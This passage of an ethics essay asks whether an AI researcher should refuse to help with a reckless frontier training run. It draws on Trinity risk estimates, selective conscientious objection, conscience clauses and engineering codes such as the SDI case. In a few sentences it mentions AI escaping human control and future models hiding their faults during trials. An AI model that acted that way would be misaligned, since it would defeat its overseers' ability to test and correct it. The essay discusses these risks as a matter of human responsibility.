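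There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck published it 14 years after the test, and later accounts don't agree on what it was. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and doesn't calculate a probability. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine. He later called it "simply impossible" and denied that there had ever been such a probability.

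Whatever Compton said, the physicists did several things that AI developers should copy. They identified a specific way the world could end and checked whether it could happen, using assumptions chosen to overstate the danger. But the public knew nothing about the question and had no chance to object. Weapons calculations were also sometimes wrong. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected, and the fallout killed people.

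### What AI researchers believe

Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), Tegmark found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The atomic bomb's designers could use well-tested laws about energy to assess the risk of runaway fusion, but nobody has comparable laws for how a superintelligent system will behave.

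Researchers therefore rely on judgement. Hubinger's figure is more than 10 percent within a decade. Nolan reports that, in the same September statement, Hubinger said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. His colleague Marks wrote that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The typical machine learning researcher in the 2022 survey gave a lower figure of 5 percent.

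A 10 percent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year. The average person's chance of dying from any cause is about 0.8 percent a year, so if Hubinger is right, AI more than doubles that chance.

These estimates could be too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to seek out safety work at Anthropic, or too low, because employees with valuable shares have reasons to play down the danger. But recklessness depends partly on what people believe when they act. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10 percent can't excuse speeding up the work by pointing out that others think it is lower.

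Ten percent is more than 30,000 times the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton. That threshold was meant for the whole bomb project, yet even the ten-in-a-million risk that Ruth's work alone added in the earlier example is more than three times as high. Defenders of AI can fairly reply that AI, unlike a bomb, might cure people, and that a technology with much larger benefits might justify a larger risk.

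### The risks of waiting

Bengio's statement that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable would rule out that reply. A year earlier, he had said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction was unacceptable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). Taken literally, a rule against all such risk gives no guidance, because waiting also carries catastrophic risk. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, either of which might otherwise cause a catastrophe.

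This objection works better against a permanent ban than against Bengio's own proposal. He wants people to build AI that they can show is under control, which means waiting for proof rather than giving up the benefits. A 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die each year from all causes. A year's delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it allowed, even if superintelligence would have ended all death. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent 8 million expected deaths and could allow far more. Nobody knows how much a year of research would lower the risk.

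Bostrom warns that a pause imposed too early could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. It could also push research into less careful countries or become a permanent ban. He prefers that the leading developer use some of its lead for extra precautions just before deployment, though he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

Ruth could accept all of this and still object to the job. Her work would help the company move quickly, but the argument from benefits also depends on the company slowing down at the end, and Anthropic, for one, has given up its commitment to pause.

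## Selective conscientious objection

Ruth objects to this company's next training run at its present speed, not to AI as such. She would gladly train the same models for a company that took longer over safety. Soldiers who would fight in some wars but not others are in a similar position, and states have been much less willing to excuse them than to excuse pacifists.

A general conscientious objector opposes all war, while a selective objector opposes a particular war. Clifford, in *Legalizing Selective Conscientious Objection*, gives three grounds for selective objection: the war has unjust aims, the army fights it immorally, or the war will probably do more harm than good.

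### Refusal, protest and evasion

Objectors also differ in how they act on their objection. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls distinguishes civil disobedience from conscientious refusal. People who engage in civil disobedience break the law openly and without violence, usually to change a law or policy. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice and accept the legal consequences. Conscientious refusal means disobeying an order or legal command addressed to oneself. Someone who refuses need not be trying to persuade anybody and may have purely religious reasons. If the person disobeys in secret, for example by sheltering people who have escaped from slavery, Rawls calls it evasion.

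Rawls admits that real cases often mix civil disobedience and conscientious refusal. He separates them partly because they need different justifications. Civil disobedience should normally wait until legal appeals have failed, but a soldier need not carry out an evil order while appealing against it.

At an AI company, refusal and protest are usually lawful. A researcher who tells her manager she won't work on a project is refusing, and one who signs an open letter is protesting. If George, the chemist in Williams's example, took the weapons job and deliberately worked slowly, that would be evasion.

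### Vitoria's rules for soldiers

In 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued in *The Second Relectio* that anyone convinced that a war is unjust must refuse to fight in it, even if the prince commands him to. He reasoned that the enemy in such a war is innocent, and that nobody can authorise killing the innocent. He applied this rule even to a subject who is mistaken about the war, because acting against one's conscience is a sin.

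He expected more of the powerful. Princes nearly always believe their own cause is just, so they must examine it carefully and listen to those who oppose the war. Senators and other advisers must examine it too, because they could prevent an unjust war and share the guilt if they don't try.

Vitoria held that ordinary subjects could trust their superiors about whether a war was just, for three reasons: a state cannot explain every decision to everyone, ordinary people could not stop the war, and a decision made by public authority after deliberation is good enough evidence that the war is just. But he thought the signs of injustice are sometimes so plain that ignorance is no excuse, as with the soldiers who crucified Christ.

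Vitoria held that a subject who merely doubts whether a war is just should fight. Adrian of Utrecht, a theologian who later became pope, had argued the opposite, because someone who fights while in doubt risks committing a mortal sin. Vitoria replied that a person can have doubts about the war without doubting that he ought to serve, as a court officer can doubt a verdict and still know that he has to carry it out. He also argued that if everyone with doubts stayed at home, the state could fall to its enemies.

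### Are soldiers on both sides equals?

Michael Walzer defended a modern version of this leniency in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He called it the moral equality of soldiers, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People lose their immunity from attack when they threaten others.
2. Soldiers on both sides of a war threaten each other.
3. Soldiers on both sides may therefore attack each other, whichever side is in the right.

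Walzer held rulers responsible for starting an unjust war and soldiers responsible only for how they fight. Most soldiers serve under pressure, out of loyalty, and with little reliable information about the war's causes.

Jeff McMahan rejects the first premise in *Killing in War* (2009). In his view, people lose their immunity only if they are responsible for an unjustified threat. If a guard draws a gun to stop an armed bank robbery, the robber can't shoot the guard and call it self-defence. Soldiers resisting an invasion are like the guard, so the invaders wrong them by killing them. Pressure and ignorance may excuse an invading soldier, but an excuse reduces the blame for a wrong act without making it permissible.

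McMahan's account of killing is more convincing, because someone who puts on a uniform to defend their country doesn't seem to forfeit the right not to be killed. But Walzer's rule has a practical advantage. Almost every army thinks it is in the right, so a law that punished soldiers merely for fighting on the wrong side would give them little reason to surrender.

People who want soldiers to obey also argue from soldiers' limited knowledge:

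1. Governments know more than soldiers do about the reasons for a war.
2. People who know less should defer to those who know more.
3. Soldiers should therefore fight unless the war is obviously unjust.

Clifford replies that the first premise is out of date. Voters and soldiers in a democracy can follow world events closely, and American officials themselves relied on CNN during both Gulf wars. Soldiers may also see things that nobody at home knows about.

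The second premise is even weaker, because a government that knows more may not be honest about it. Vitoria held that, ignorance aside, a war can't be just on both sides. When two governments fight, at least one is therefore in the wrong, though both will usually claim to be right. A soldier who knew only that his government called its war just would have at best an even chance of fighting on the right side, which is a poor basis for killing people. But refusing can also lead to deaths if the war is just, so the argument for deferring is strongest when an invader is at the border and weakest when the government has chosen a distant war.

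Rawls similarly thought citizens needed "a discriminating conscientious refusal to engage in war in certain circumstances", because states often have predatory aims and people tend to go along.

### Gillette and Negre

A federal court convicted Guy Gillette of failing to report for the draft during the Vietnam War. He was willing to fight in defence of the United States or in a United Nations peacekeeping war, but considered the Vietnam War unjust. He based his refusal on what he called "a humanist approach to religion".

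Louis Negre, a devout Catholic, had views on Vietnam when the army drafted him, but he wanted to hear the army's explanation for the war before taking a stand. By the end of his infantry training, he had concluded that going to Vietnam would violate everything his religion had taught him. The army denied him a discharge, and he then refused to ship out. After a court-martial acquitted him, he asked a federal court to order the army to release him.

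The law exempted anyone who, because of "religious training and belief", was "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form". Earlier rulings had extended this to people with deeply held ethical beliefs, and nobody questioned either man's sincerity. On 8 March 1971, in *Gillette v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one that opposing only one war was not enough to qualify.

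Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, held that the words could only mean all war. Gillette and Negre argued that this reading violated the First Amendment's protection of religion, because it favoured faiths that forbid all war over faiths that distinguish just wars from unjust ones. Marshall answered that Congress had neutral reasons for the limit, mainly fairness in deciding who serves when not everyone has to.

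People can object to a particular war because of its legality, its purpose, its weapons, the country's allies or the likely result. Marshall thought officials would struggle to separate conscience from ordinary political disagreement. Events could also remove the reason for an objection soon after the objector won an exemption. If two men had the same objection, the one with more education or better advice would be more likely to succeed. People might then resent a system that seemed to choose unfairly who went to war.

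A government commission had also warned that exempting selective objectors could encourage people to choose which laws to obey. It feared that exemptions would weaken the resolve of men who had the same doubts about the war but felt bound by a democratic decision. Marshall took this concern seriously but did not rely on it alone, since it could justify refusing every conscientious exemption. He also held that the government's need to raise an army fairly justified the burden on Gillette's and Negre's religious freedom.

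Justice William O. Douglas dissented in both cases. In Gillette's case, he argued that the First Amendment protects conscience as well as religion, and that the law discriminated in favour of religious people. In Negre's case, he quoted Vitoria. As Douglas understood it, Catholic teaching required Negre to serve in just wars and refuse unjust ones, so the law denied him an exemption for doing what his church demanded.

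The second dissent is stronger. The lower courts had not rejected Gillette for being a humanist, so unequal treatment of religious and secular beliefs wasn't really the problem. Negre's case shows the problem with the actual rule, which protected a pacifist who followed his conscience but not a Catholic who did the same.

### Testing the Court's reasons

Marshall was right that selective objections are harder to judge than pacifism, but officials already had to decide whether people claiming to be pacifists were sincere. He conceded that any system that considers individual differences can produce erratic decisions. The law also required exempt objectors to do noncombatant or civilian work. If selective objectors had to do equally long and demanding service, people would have less to gain by pretending, and officials could question them less closely. This would reduce the unfairness but not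 remove it, because civilian work is still much safer than combat.

The point about changing circumstances is weaker. Officials could review an exemption if the war changed. Marshall himself accepted that a pacifist can be sincere while admitting he might change his mind, and a selective objector deserves the same allowance.

Resentment is a serious problem under conscription because excusing Gillette could mean sending another man in his place. Even so, Marshall decided only whether Congress had acceptable reasons for its rule, and he said it would not have been unreasonable for Congress to exempt selective objectors. Congress has never done so. The Selective Service System, which would run any future American draft, still says that objecting to a particular war is not enough for an exemption, even on religious grounds.

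The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray saw a public benefit in selective objection. In *Selective Conscientious Objection* (1967), he complained that Americans swung between absolute pacifism and accepting any amount of force once a war had begun. He hoped the campaign for selective objection would help the country find a more discriminating doctrine. When objectors have to explain why a particular war is unjust, they give others a standard for judging later wars.

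### When a right becomes a duty

Nobody conscripts AI researchers, so Ruth can legally turn the job down, or take it and later resign. The Court's main worry also doesn't apply, because anyone who takes her place will have volunteered. She has the right to refuse, but she still needs to know whether she has a duty to.

Vitoria's reasons for excusing ordinary subjects mostly don't apply to a researcher asked to work on a frontier training run. A company can explain its safety decisions to its staff far more easily than a king could explain a war to his subjects. Managers may listen to skilled employees who are hard to replace. Above all, no public authority has decided that the training run should go ahead. A senior researcher who helps plan the run is closer to one of Vitoria's senators, who had to examine the prince's reasons for war.

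Vitoria's advice to fight when in doubt also doesn't apply easily to Ruth, because it depended on loyalty to a state that might otherwise fall. Her employer could say that a careless rival will win if she stays away, but her absence alone is unlikely to decide the race, and she doesn't owe a company what Vitoria thought subjects owed their prince. Adrian's rule would be too strict, since almost anyone working on a new technology has some doubts about it. A more reasonable rule is that if she has doubts, she has a duty to investigate them before she helps.

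The excuses that McMahan allows soldiers are also weaker for AI researchers. Gillette faced criminal punishment for refusing, while most AI researchers would lose a well-paid job and find another. Losing the job is worse for someone who supports a family or whose right to stay in the country depends on it. Researchers may also have seen test results that the public hasn't, though a researcher on one team may know little about what other teams have found.

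A researcher who has good evidence that a training run is reckless, and who can leave without serious hardship, has a duty not to help carry it out. This doesn't settle whether she may do other work at the same company. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, Negre's lawyer recalled a lower-court judge's remark that Negre would be aiding the war even if he served only in the United States. In response, the lawyer distinguished close from remote participation, giving the example of a railway switchman in Kansas who opposed the Second World War but kept operating the switches. A security engineer who objects to a training run can make a similar distinction.

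### Objecting to AI, a company, a project or a pace

Most AI researchers who object to some of the field's work are selective about it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that 225 of the 306 respondents asked about lethal autonomous weapons opposed other people working on them, compared with only 40 of the 281 asked about military logistics. Among those who opposed work on the weapons, 75 percent said they would actively avoid such a project if their organisation took it on, and 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to. These are predictions, and fewer may follow through, because resigning is harder than saying one would.

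An AI researcher's objection can be much wider than one project, and its scope determines what an employer could do about it:

| Objection to | Closest military case | What could end it | Would a transfer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI | Pacifism | A change of mind about the technology | No |
| One company | Refusing to serve a particular regime | New leaders or binding limits on them | No, but another employer might |
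| One project | Refusing a particular war or weapon | Cancelling the project or restricting its use | Usually |
| The present pace | Believing a war will do more harm than good | More time for safety, or evidence that less is needed | Only if the new work doesn't add to the pace |

Someone who opposes all frontier AI has no reason to join a company that builds it, except perhaps to change its course. Someone who objects to only one company can work for another, but has to check that the new employer is really better. Someone who objects only to particular uses may also resign if the employer won't drop them. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori left because of current military contracts rather than fears about an AI apocalypse.

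Ruth's objection to the pace is the hardest to accommodate. If the company moved her from pretraining to inference, her work would still help it earn money for its next training run. Her objection also depends on facts that change, which Marshall saw as a weakness. For Ruth it can be an advantage, because she can say what would satisfy her, such as independent evaluators confirming that the safeguards work. If she writes this down before she starts, the company will find it harder to change the standard later, and she will find it harder to talk herself out of it once she enjoys the work.

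### A conscience clause for AI researchers

Resignation is a blunt way to object to one project. A conscience clause would let employees refuse certain work and keep their jobs. In 2018, Microsoft offered to let staff who objected to military work move to other projects. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind employees in London want a union agreement that lets them refuse projects on ethical grounds.

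A conscience clause first has to define what counts as taking part. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has to "participate" in an abortion against their conscience, except when the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Glasgow midwives who coordinated a labour ward argued that this also allowed them to refuse to supervise staff caring for abortion patients. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the right to refuse covers only hands-on participation. A similarly narrow clause for AI work would let a researcher refuse to train a targeting model but would not let an engineer refuse to run the computers for it.

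Employees also need to know what their work is for, or they can't use even a generous right of refusal. This is difficult with general-purpose models, because a customer may find a new use after training is finished. The company should therefore tell staff about new military and other high-risk uses and let them object then.

The employer can ask for a sincere written statement of what the person refuses to do and why. It shouldn't require the reasons to be religious, or reject them for being political. Even Marshall accepted that a political judgement could be rooted in conscience. The employer could accept a short statement and let a colleague help write it, to avoid favouring the most articulate staff. It would need to look further only if there were evidence of bad faith, such as an employee objecting to every dull assignment.

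Clifford thinks soldiers should object as soon as they reach their judgement and stay at their posts until the military accepts their discharge. A soldier who objects only when ordered to attack a fortified position looks afraid. AI staff should likewise give prompt notice, and a security engineer shouldn't walk out during a cyberattack. But staff shouldn't have to continue the disputed work while managers consider their request, since a training run might finish before the managers decide.

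Employers should reassign objectors to comparable work that doesn't serve the same purpose. A clause without penalties makes it harder to test whether an objection is sincere. Rawls observed that people who engage in civil disobedience have to make some sacrifice to convince others that they are serious, and such a clause removes that sacrifice. Making the new job about as demanding as the old one would solve most of the problem, because employees would have little reason to fake an objection.

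The clause also has to protect pay, promotion and shares. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how its authors prepared students for a manager who answers an objection with a threat of dismissal. Such a threat may be enough for someone with a mortgage or a family. Managers can also punish people less openly, by leaving them out of interesting projects, so the employee needs someone outside the management chain to appeal to. A clause for Ruth might read:

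> The employee may decline to help train a model until independent evaluators have confirmed its safeguards. She will give her reasons in writing as soon as she can. The company will relieve her of the work at once and offer her a comparable post within 30 days, with no loss of pay, shares or prospects. Either side may appeal to an arbitrator both have approved.

Most companies would resist this version, because it makes their release schedule part of an employment contract. They would probably also want an exception for staff they cannot replace, which would remove the protection from the people whose refusal mattered most. Medicine has a good reason to limit refusals, since patients suffer if every doctor in a region objects. A delayed AI product is a less serious harm, and the objectors may think the delay is a benefit.

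### The duty to refer

Many medical bodies expect doctors who refuse a treatment to refer the patient to someone who will provide it. In Ontario the regulator requires an "effective referral", and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the rule in 2019 after Christian doctors challenged it. Supporters argue that patients depend on doctors for access to lawful care, and that a delay can do lasting harm. Opponents reply that a doctor who believes a procedure kills an innocent person can't in good conscience arrange for a colleague to perform it. The doctors have a point about complicity, since a referral does contribute to the procedure. But a licensed profession controls access to treatment, so its members have a duty not to leave patients without a way to get it.

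Ruth has no patient who depends on her, and her employer can advertise for another researcher but isn't entitled to her help in finding one. She should hand over her code and explain anything that would be dangerous if misunderstood, but she need not recommend or train a successor for work she considers reckless. A security engineer owes more, because the public could suffer if the weights were left unguarded for even a few days.

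A conscience clause protects the objecting employee more than it protects the public. If a company can quietly move each objector to another team, the project continues with staff who don't object, and outsiders may never learn that anyone refused. The company should therefore publish how many people have declined each kind of work, without naming them, and employees should keep the right to object publicly after a transfer.

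## What engineering codes say about refusal

A conscience clause protects Ruth only at a company that has agreed to it, whereas a professional code of ethics applies to members wherever they work. If every qualified pretraining researcher had a duty to refuse reckless work, a company that lost Ruth couldn't simply hire someone else to do it. Engineers have had codes like this for decades, and at least one sometimes requires them to refuse work.

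### Three codes compared

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) last revised its code in July 2019. The IEEE, an international society for electrical and computer engineers, has a much shorter code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. All three societies expect members to put the public first, but they differ over what a member should do when an employer disagrees.

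| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Put the public's safety, health and welfare first | The same duty | Put the public good first, avoid harm and justify any harm that is intended |
| Being overruled | If life or property is in danger, tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | No clause | Report the risk; if leaders don't act, whistleblowing "may be necessary" |
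| Reporting outside the employer | Required when another authority is the appropriate one to tell | Disclose dangers promptly, but no mention of to whom | Permitted after careful assessment |
| Confidential information | Keep it unless the law or the code allows or requires disclosure | No clause | Keep it unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code |
| Refusing work | Required if the employer insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards | No clause | Permitted on ethical grounds |

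Only the NSPE makes refusal a duty, and its current rule mentions only plans that fall short of "applicable engineering standards". Engineers must not "complete, sign, or seal" such plans, and if the employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. In 1965 the rule also covered designs that were unsafe for the public. Under the current wording, an engineer who thinks a design is dangerous even though it meets every standard has a clear duty to report it but no express duty to withdraw.

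The ACM code gives members wider freedom to refuse work. Its clause on competence ends by making a member's own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment, so members don't have to show that anyone is in danger. But the ACM describes the code as aspirational, and its principles all complete the phrase "A computing professional should". Going along with bad work therefore means falling short of an ideal, which is easier to accept than breaking a rule.

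None of the three societies forbids weapons work. ACM members who build something meant to do harm must make sure the harm is ethically justified. The ACM's booklet suggests a classroom exercise about Pat, who is writing guidance software for a bomb designed to destroy missile sites. Pat sees no need for accuracy, because the bomb destroys everything in an area a kilometre across. Students identify the people and the parts of the ACM's code of ethics that Pat has overlooked.

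### Machinery the engineers thought unsafe

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code to particular cases. In Case 65-12, one company designed machinery and gave the plans to a second company, which was to build it. The second company's engineers believed that the plans contained miscalculations and that the finished machinery might endanger the lives of people near it. The designers replied that the plans were safe. The second company's managers then told their engineers to go ahead.

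At that time the code barred engineers from completing, signing or sealing unsafe plans. The designers had already finished the plans, so on a literal reading these engineers were free to build the machine. The board rejected that reading as too narrow and held that the rule was meant to keep engineers from taking part "in any way" in work that endangers the public. Because the two teams honestly disagreed, the board recommended sending the question to impartial experts, such as a technical society in the field. It said the engineers "should refuse" to work on the machine until they were satisfied that it was safe, even if they lost their jobs as a result.

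This ruling is stricter than anything in the three current codes. It required the engineers to act on their own professional judgement even though other qualified people disagreed, and the duty covered people who had neither designed nor approved the product. If AI researchers had the same duty, an inference engineer who thought a model was unsafe couldn't excuse helping to run it by saying that another team had trained it.

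In NSPE Case 82-5, the board described its earlier ruling more mildly, recalling that it had found the engineers "ethically justified in refusing", which makes refusal permitted rather than required. It used the same words in a later opinion that appears in TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict*, but it also called protecting the public "the higher obligation" when an engineer's loyalties conflict.

### An engineer who objected to waste

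Case 82-5 concerned an engineer at a large defence contractor who checked subcontractors' plans. He told his managers that one subcontractor's plans would cause excessive cost and delay, and urged them to have the work redone. They refused and, after more memos on both sides, put a critical note in his personnel file, then placed him on three months' probation with a warning that he could lose his job. He kept insisting that the company owed it to the public to save the money, and asked the board whether he had a duty, or at least a right, to continue.

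Nobody's safety was at stake, but the board thought dismissing the case for that reason would be too narrow, since wasting public money also affects public welfare. It still concluded that the code requires engineers to withdraw and report only when the public is in danger, so the engineer had no duty to continue his campaign or take it outside the company. He did have an ethical right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience". The board warned that people who exercise this right may well lose their jobs.

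In an earlier case, 61-10, engineers objected to redesigning a commercial product at a lower quality. The board held that this was a business decision for management, but that the engineers had to point out any safety hazards in the new design. Under the three rulings, engineers have a professional duty to refuse work that endangers people and may refuse work that wastes public money as a matter of conscience, but the decision is management's when the product is only of lower quality.

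An AI researcher who thinks a training run could end in a loss of control is objecting to a danger, so the reasoning of Case 65-12 applies. The objection of Sofia Liguori, who left Google DeepMind over its military contracts, is harder to classify. Software that does what a lawful military customer ordered may meet every engineering standard, and the board's opinions don't settle whether "the public" includes people in the country where an army uses it. Under the board's approach, most objections to military work would probably count as matters of conscience, which makes them no less serious but means that colleagues who stay haven't broken a professional rule.

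### David Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI, which critics called Star Wars. SDI was a research programme on a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect a launch, calculate each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check which shots had hit. The programme's office hoped to spend $33 billion over six years.

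In 1985 the office invited David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, to join a nine-member computing advisory panel that paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had helped develop software for a Navy fighter-bomber and had no objection to weapons work in general. He attended one meeting, thought the problem through, and resigned on 28 June. Mohr (1985) reported the resignation in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

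*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas had sent with his letter. They begin by explaining why software is less reliable than most engineering products. In a conventional machine, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers can test it at several points and trust it at the points between. A large program has an enormous number of states, and how it behaves in one state may be no guide to how it behaves in the next. People therefore come to trust a program mainly by using it and correcting the errors that turn up.

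Parnas argued that this couldn't happen with missile defence:

- The program would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose behaviour its designers couldn't know before the battle.
- The enemy would attack the network itself, so nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would still be working.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before relying on it.
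- The battle would be over too soon for anyone to repair the program. The armed forces were used to fixing software in the field. Helicopters took programmers out to Navy ships, and army trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.
- The system would need more software than any earlier project, and separate teams would keep changing their own parts of it.

Parnas also considered artificial intelligence, programs that write programs, and mathematical proofs of correctness, and expected none of them to solve the problem. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident the system would work, which is a weaker claim than that it was bound to fail, but was enough for his purpose. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) pointed out that a country that didn't trust its shield would have to keep its nuclear deterrent, so the shield would not achieve Reagan's goal even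 if the software happened to be perfect.

### The duties Parnas drew from it

Parnas told the SDI office that it was "our duty, as scientists and engineers," to answer that they had no "technological magic," and that the President and the public should know this. Stanford University's *Obligations*, a teaching page on the case, lists three duties he later set out: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore ethics, and must make sure they are solving a real problem rather than just pleasing their superiors.

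The last of these explains why he didn't take the money and do useful research. Supporters of SDI suggested funding it even if the shield proved impossible, because the research would be valuable anyway. Parnas thought military funding was an inefficient way to produce good research. He also said that many scientists saw the programme as "a pot of gold" and an exciting puzzle. Pretraining research is also well paid and absorbing, so Ruth could ask herself whether she would think it worth doing if it were neither.

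The NSPE code requires engineers to tell a client when they believe a project won't succeed, and Parnas's letter did that. He worried both that the project would waste money and that Americans would rely on a defence that might not work. Whether he also had a duty to resign depends on which harm mattered more. If it was mainly the wasted money, Case 82-5 would leave the decision to his conscience. If it was the reliance on a doubtful defence, Americans' safety was at stake and the stricter reasoning of Case 65-12 applies.

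### Replies from supporters of the research

Commander James Offutt of the SDI office conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current programming methods wouldn't be reliable enough. But he said that SDI was a research programme and that the office had asked Parnas and the other advisers to look for better methods. He was convinced that computer simulations could provide realistic tests.

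This is a reasonable answer to someone who says that a problem is unsolved, but a poor one to someone who says that no research will solve it. The panel had little room for the second view because, as Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*, its task was to recommend a research programme for solving the computing problems. An adviser who thought there should be no such programme could have stayed and dissented, but would still have been refusing the panel's assignment.

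Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, defended the panel's Eastport report. They said it dealt only with technical and management questions, and proposing national policy was not their job. They were right that engineers have no special authority to decide whether a country should want a missile shield. But whether the shield would let the country give up its deterrent depended partly on its software, and the public relied on people like them to assess that.

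The computer scientist John McCarthy kept drafts of a sharper reply. One, SAILDART's *Statement on SDI* (1985), denies that any principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write. It cites AT&T's telephone switching software, with close to 50 million lines, as a success. Another, SAILDART's *Computing for SDI* (1985), adds that the telephone software worked when AT&T switched it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. It proposes computer-checked proofs and simulations harsher than a real war, and argues that a defence doesn't have to be perfect to deter an attack.

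The telephone example shows that Parnas couldn't base his case on size alone. It doesn't answer his other points, because no enemy was trying to destroy the telephone network and engineers could repair it the next day. The deterrence argument is stronger, since an imperfect shield might still make an attacker hesitate. But it changes the goal, because Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a shield that only adds to deterrence leaves them in place.

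The drafts also accuse the critics of exaggerating how relevant their expertise was in order to support a political cause. AI researchers who warn of extinction face the same charge. Parnas's best protection against this charge was to publish his reasons in language that others could check, and to leave out the political arguments about SDI. He told the office that it would certainly find experts who disagreed with him. His resignation could not stop the programme, so its value lay in informing the public.

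### How well the codes fit AI

A state can stop a licensed engineer from practising by taking away the licence, but nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model. Parnas (1994), in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers*, noted that people often enter software engineering with neither an engineering education nor professional registration. The ACM's complaints procedure covers only its own members, and a pretraining researcher who lost her membership could keep working. Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on the ACM's 2018 code, told Xconomy that the society had disciplined or expelled some people under the previous code, but "It didn't happen a lot" (*New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, 2018). He said the aim now was to talk with people and help them put right any harm.

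A code that nobody enforces can still help a person who refuses. Ruth could point to a rule her profession wrote before the dispute, and a manager would find that harder to dismiss as a personal objection. But the rule has to be clear, which is difficult when frontier AI has no agreed safety standard. The NSPE's duty to withdraw depends on "applicable engineering standards", but frontier AI companies largely write their own safety rules and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

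The ACM comes closer to addressing the problem. It singles out machine learning as needing "extraordinary care", and it tells members that if a system's future risks cannot be reliably predicted, they must reassess those risks frequently or the system "should not be deployed". But a company can satisfy this rule by testing its models often, and the rule applies to deployment, whereas the agents that caused trouble at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 did so during research and testing. The ACM also expects computing professionals to see that someone develops standards of care for systems that society depends on, if none exist. Ruth should take that duty seriously, but she could fulfil it on some evenings and still train models during the day.

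The harms are also different in kind. The engineers in Case 65-12 could point to particular miscalculations and to the people who would be standing near the machine. Ruth estimates a 10 percent risk to everyone, and other experts put the figure much lower. Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the duty to refuse, since an engineer who gave a bridge a one-in-ten chance of collapsing would refuse to approve it. But a second engineer could check the calculations for the bridge, and nobody can check Ruth's estimate in the same way.

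Parnas offers a way around this difficulty. He could show that nobody had good grounds for trusting the missile shield without predicting how it would fail. Researchers who say that no one can yet reliably align a highly capable model make the same sort of argument. It requires more confidence as the possible harm gets larger and the chance to correct a mistake gets smaller. It doesn't require perfect software, and Parnas himself had spent years on military programs that contained bugs. A frontier model that might escape control does badly on this test. A defender of the company could answer that models, unlike the shield, go through months of trials in which people find and fix faults. That is a good answer for today's models, but it gets weaker if future ones can hide their faults during the trials.

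The rules on competence may fit AI better than the rules on safety do. NSPE members may accept only work that they are qualified for by education or experience. IEEE members who lack the training may do the work after fully disclosing their limitations. No one has experience of controlling a system more capable than people. These rules are surely meant for someone who lacks skills that colleagues have, so it would be a stretch to call the whole field unqualified. But a company that doesn't know how to control what it is building should at least meet the IEEE's condition and disclose that fully.

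Professional codes don't cover Ruth's objection that the industry as a whole is moving too fast. They deal with defects that an engineer can find by inspecting a product, and the industry could be moving too fast even if each model her company trains passes its tests.

Some critics would rather not extend the codes at all. *A critique of positive responsibility in computing* (2008) argues that broad duties to prevent harm are vague and counterproductive, because they oblige programmers to satisfy social needs that nobody has the authority to define. This is a good objection to a rule requiring members to contribute to human well-being, since people disagree about what that involves, but it is much weaker against a rule forbidding members to help with work they believe is likely to kill people.

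### Oaths and new proposals

In his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, half a century after he left Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for people starting a scientific career. He also welcomed a pledge that American students in the Pugwash movement had written. Signers promise to consider the ethics of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose intended to harm people or the environment.

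Most AI researchers could sign the pledge because of the word "intended". A weapons designer would struggle to sign it, but the pretraining lead at a reckless company intends no harm and could sign it sincerely. An oath meant to stop reckless work would have to mention risk. It would also need someone to interpret it, as the NSPE's board interpreted its code when it decided that building a machine counted as taking part in an unsafe design.

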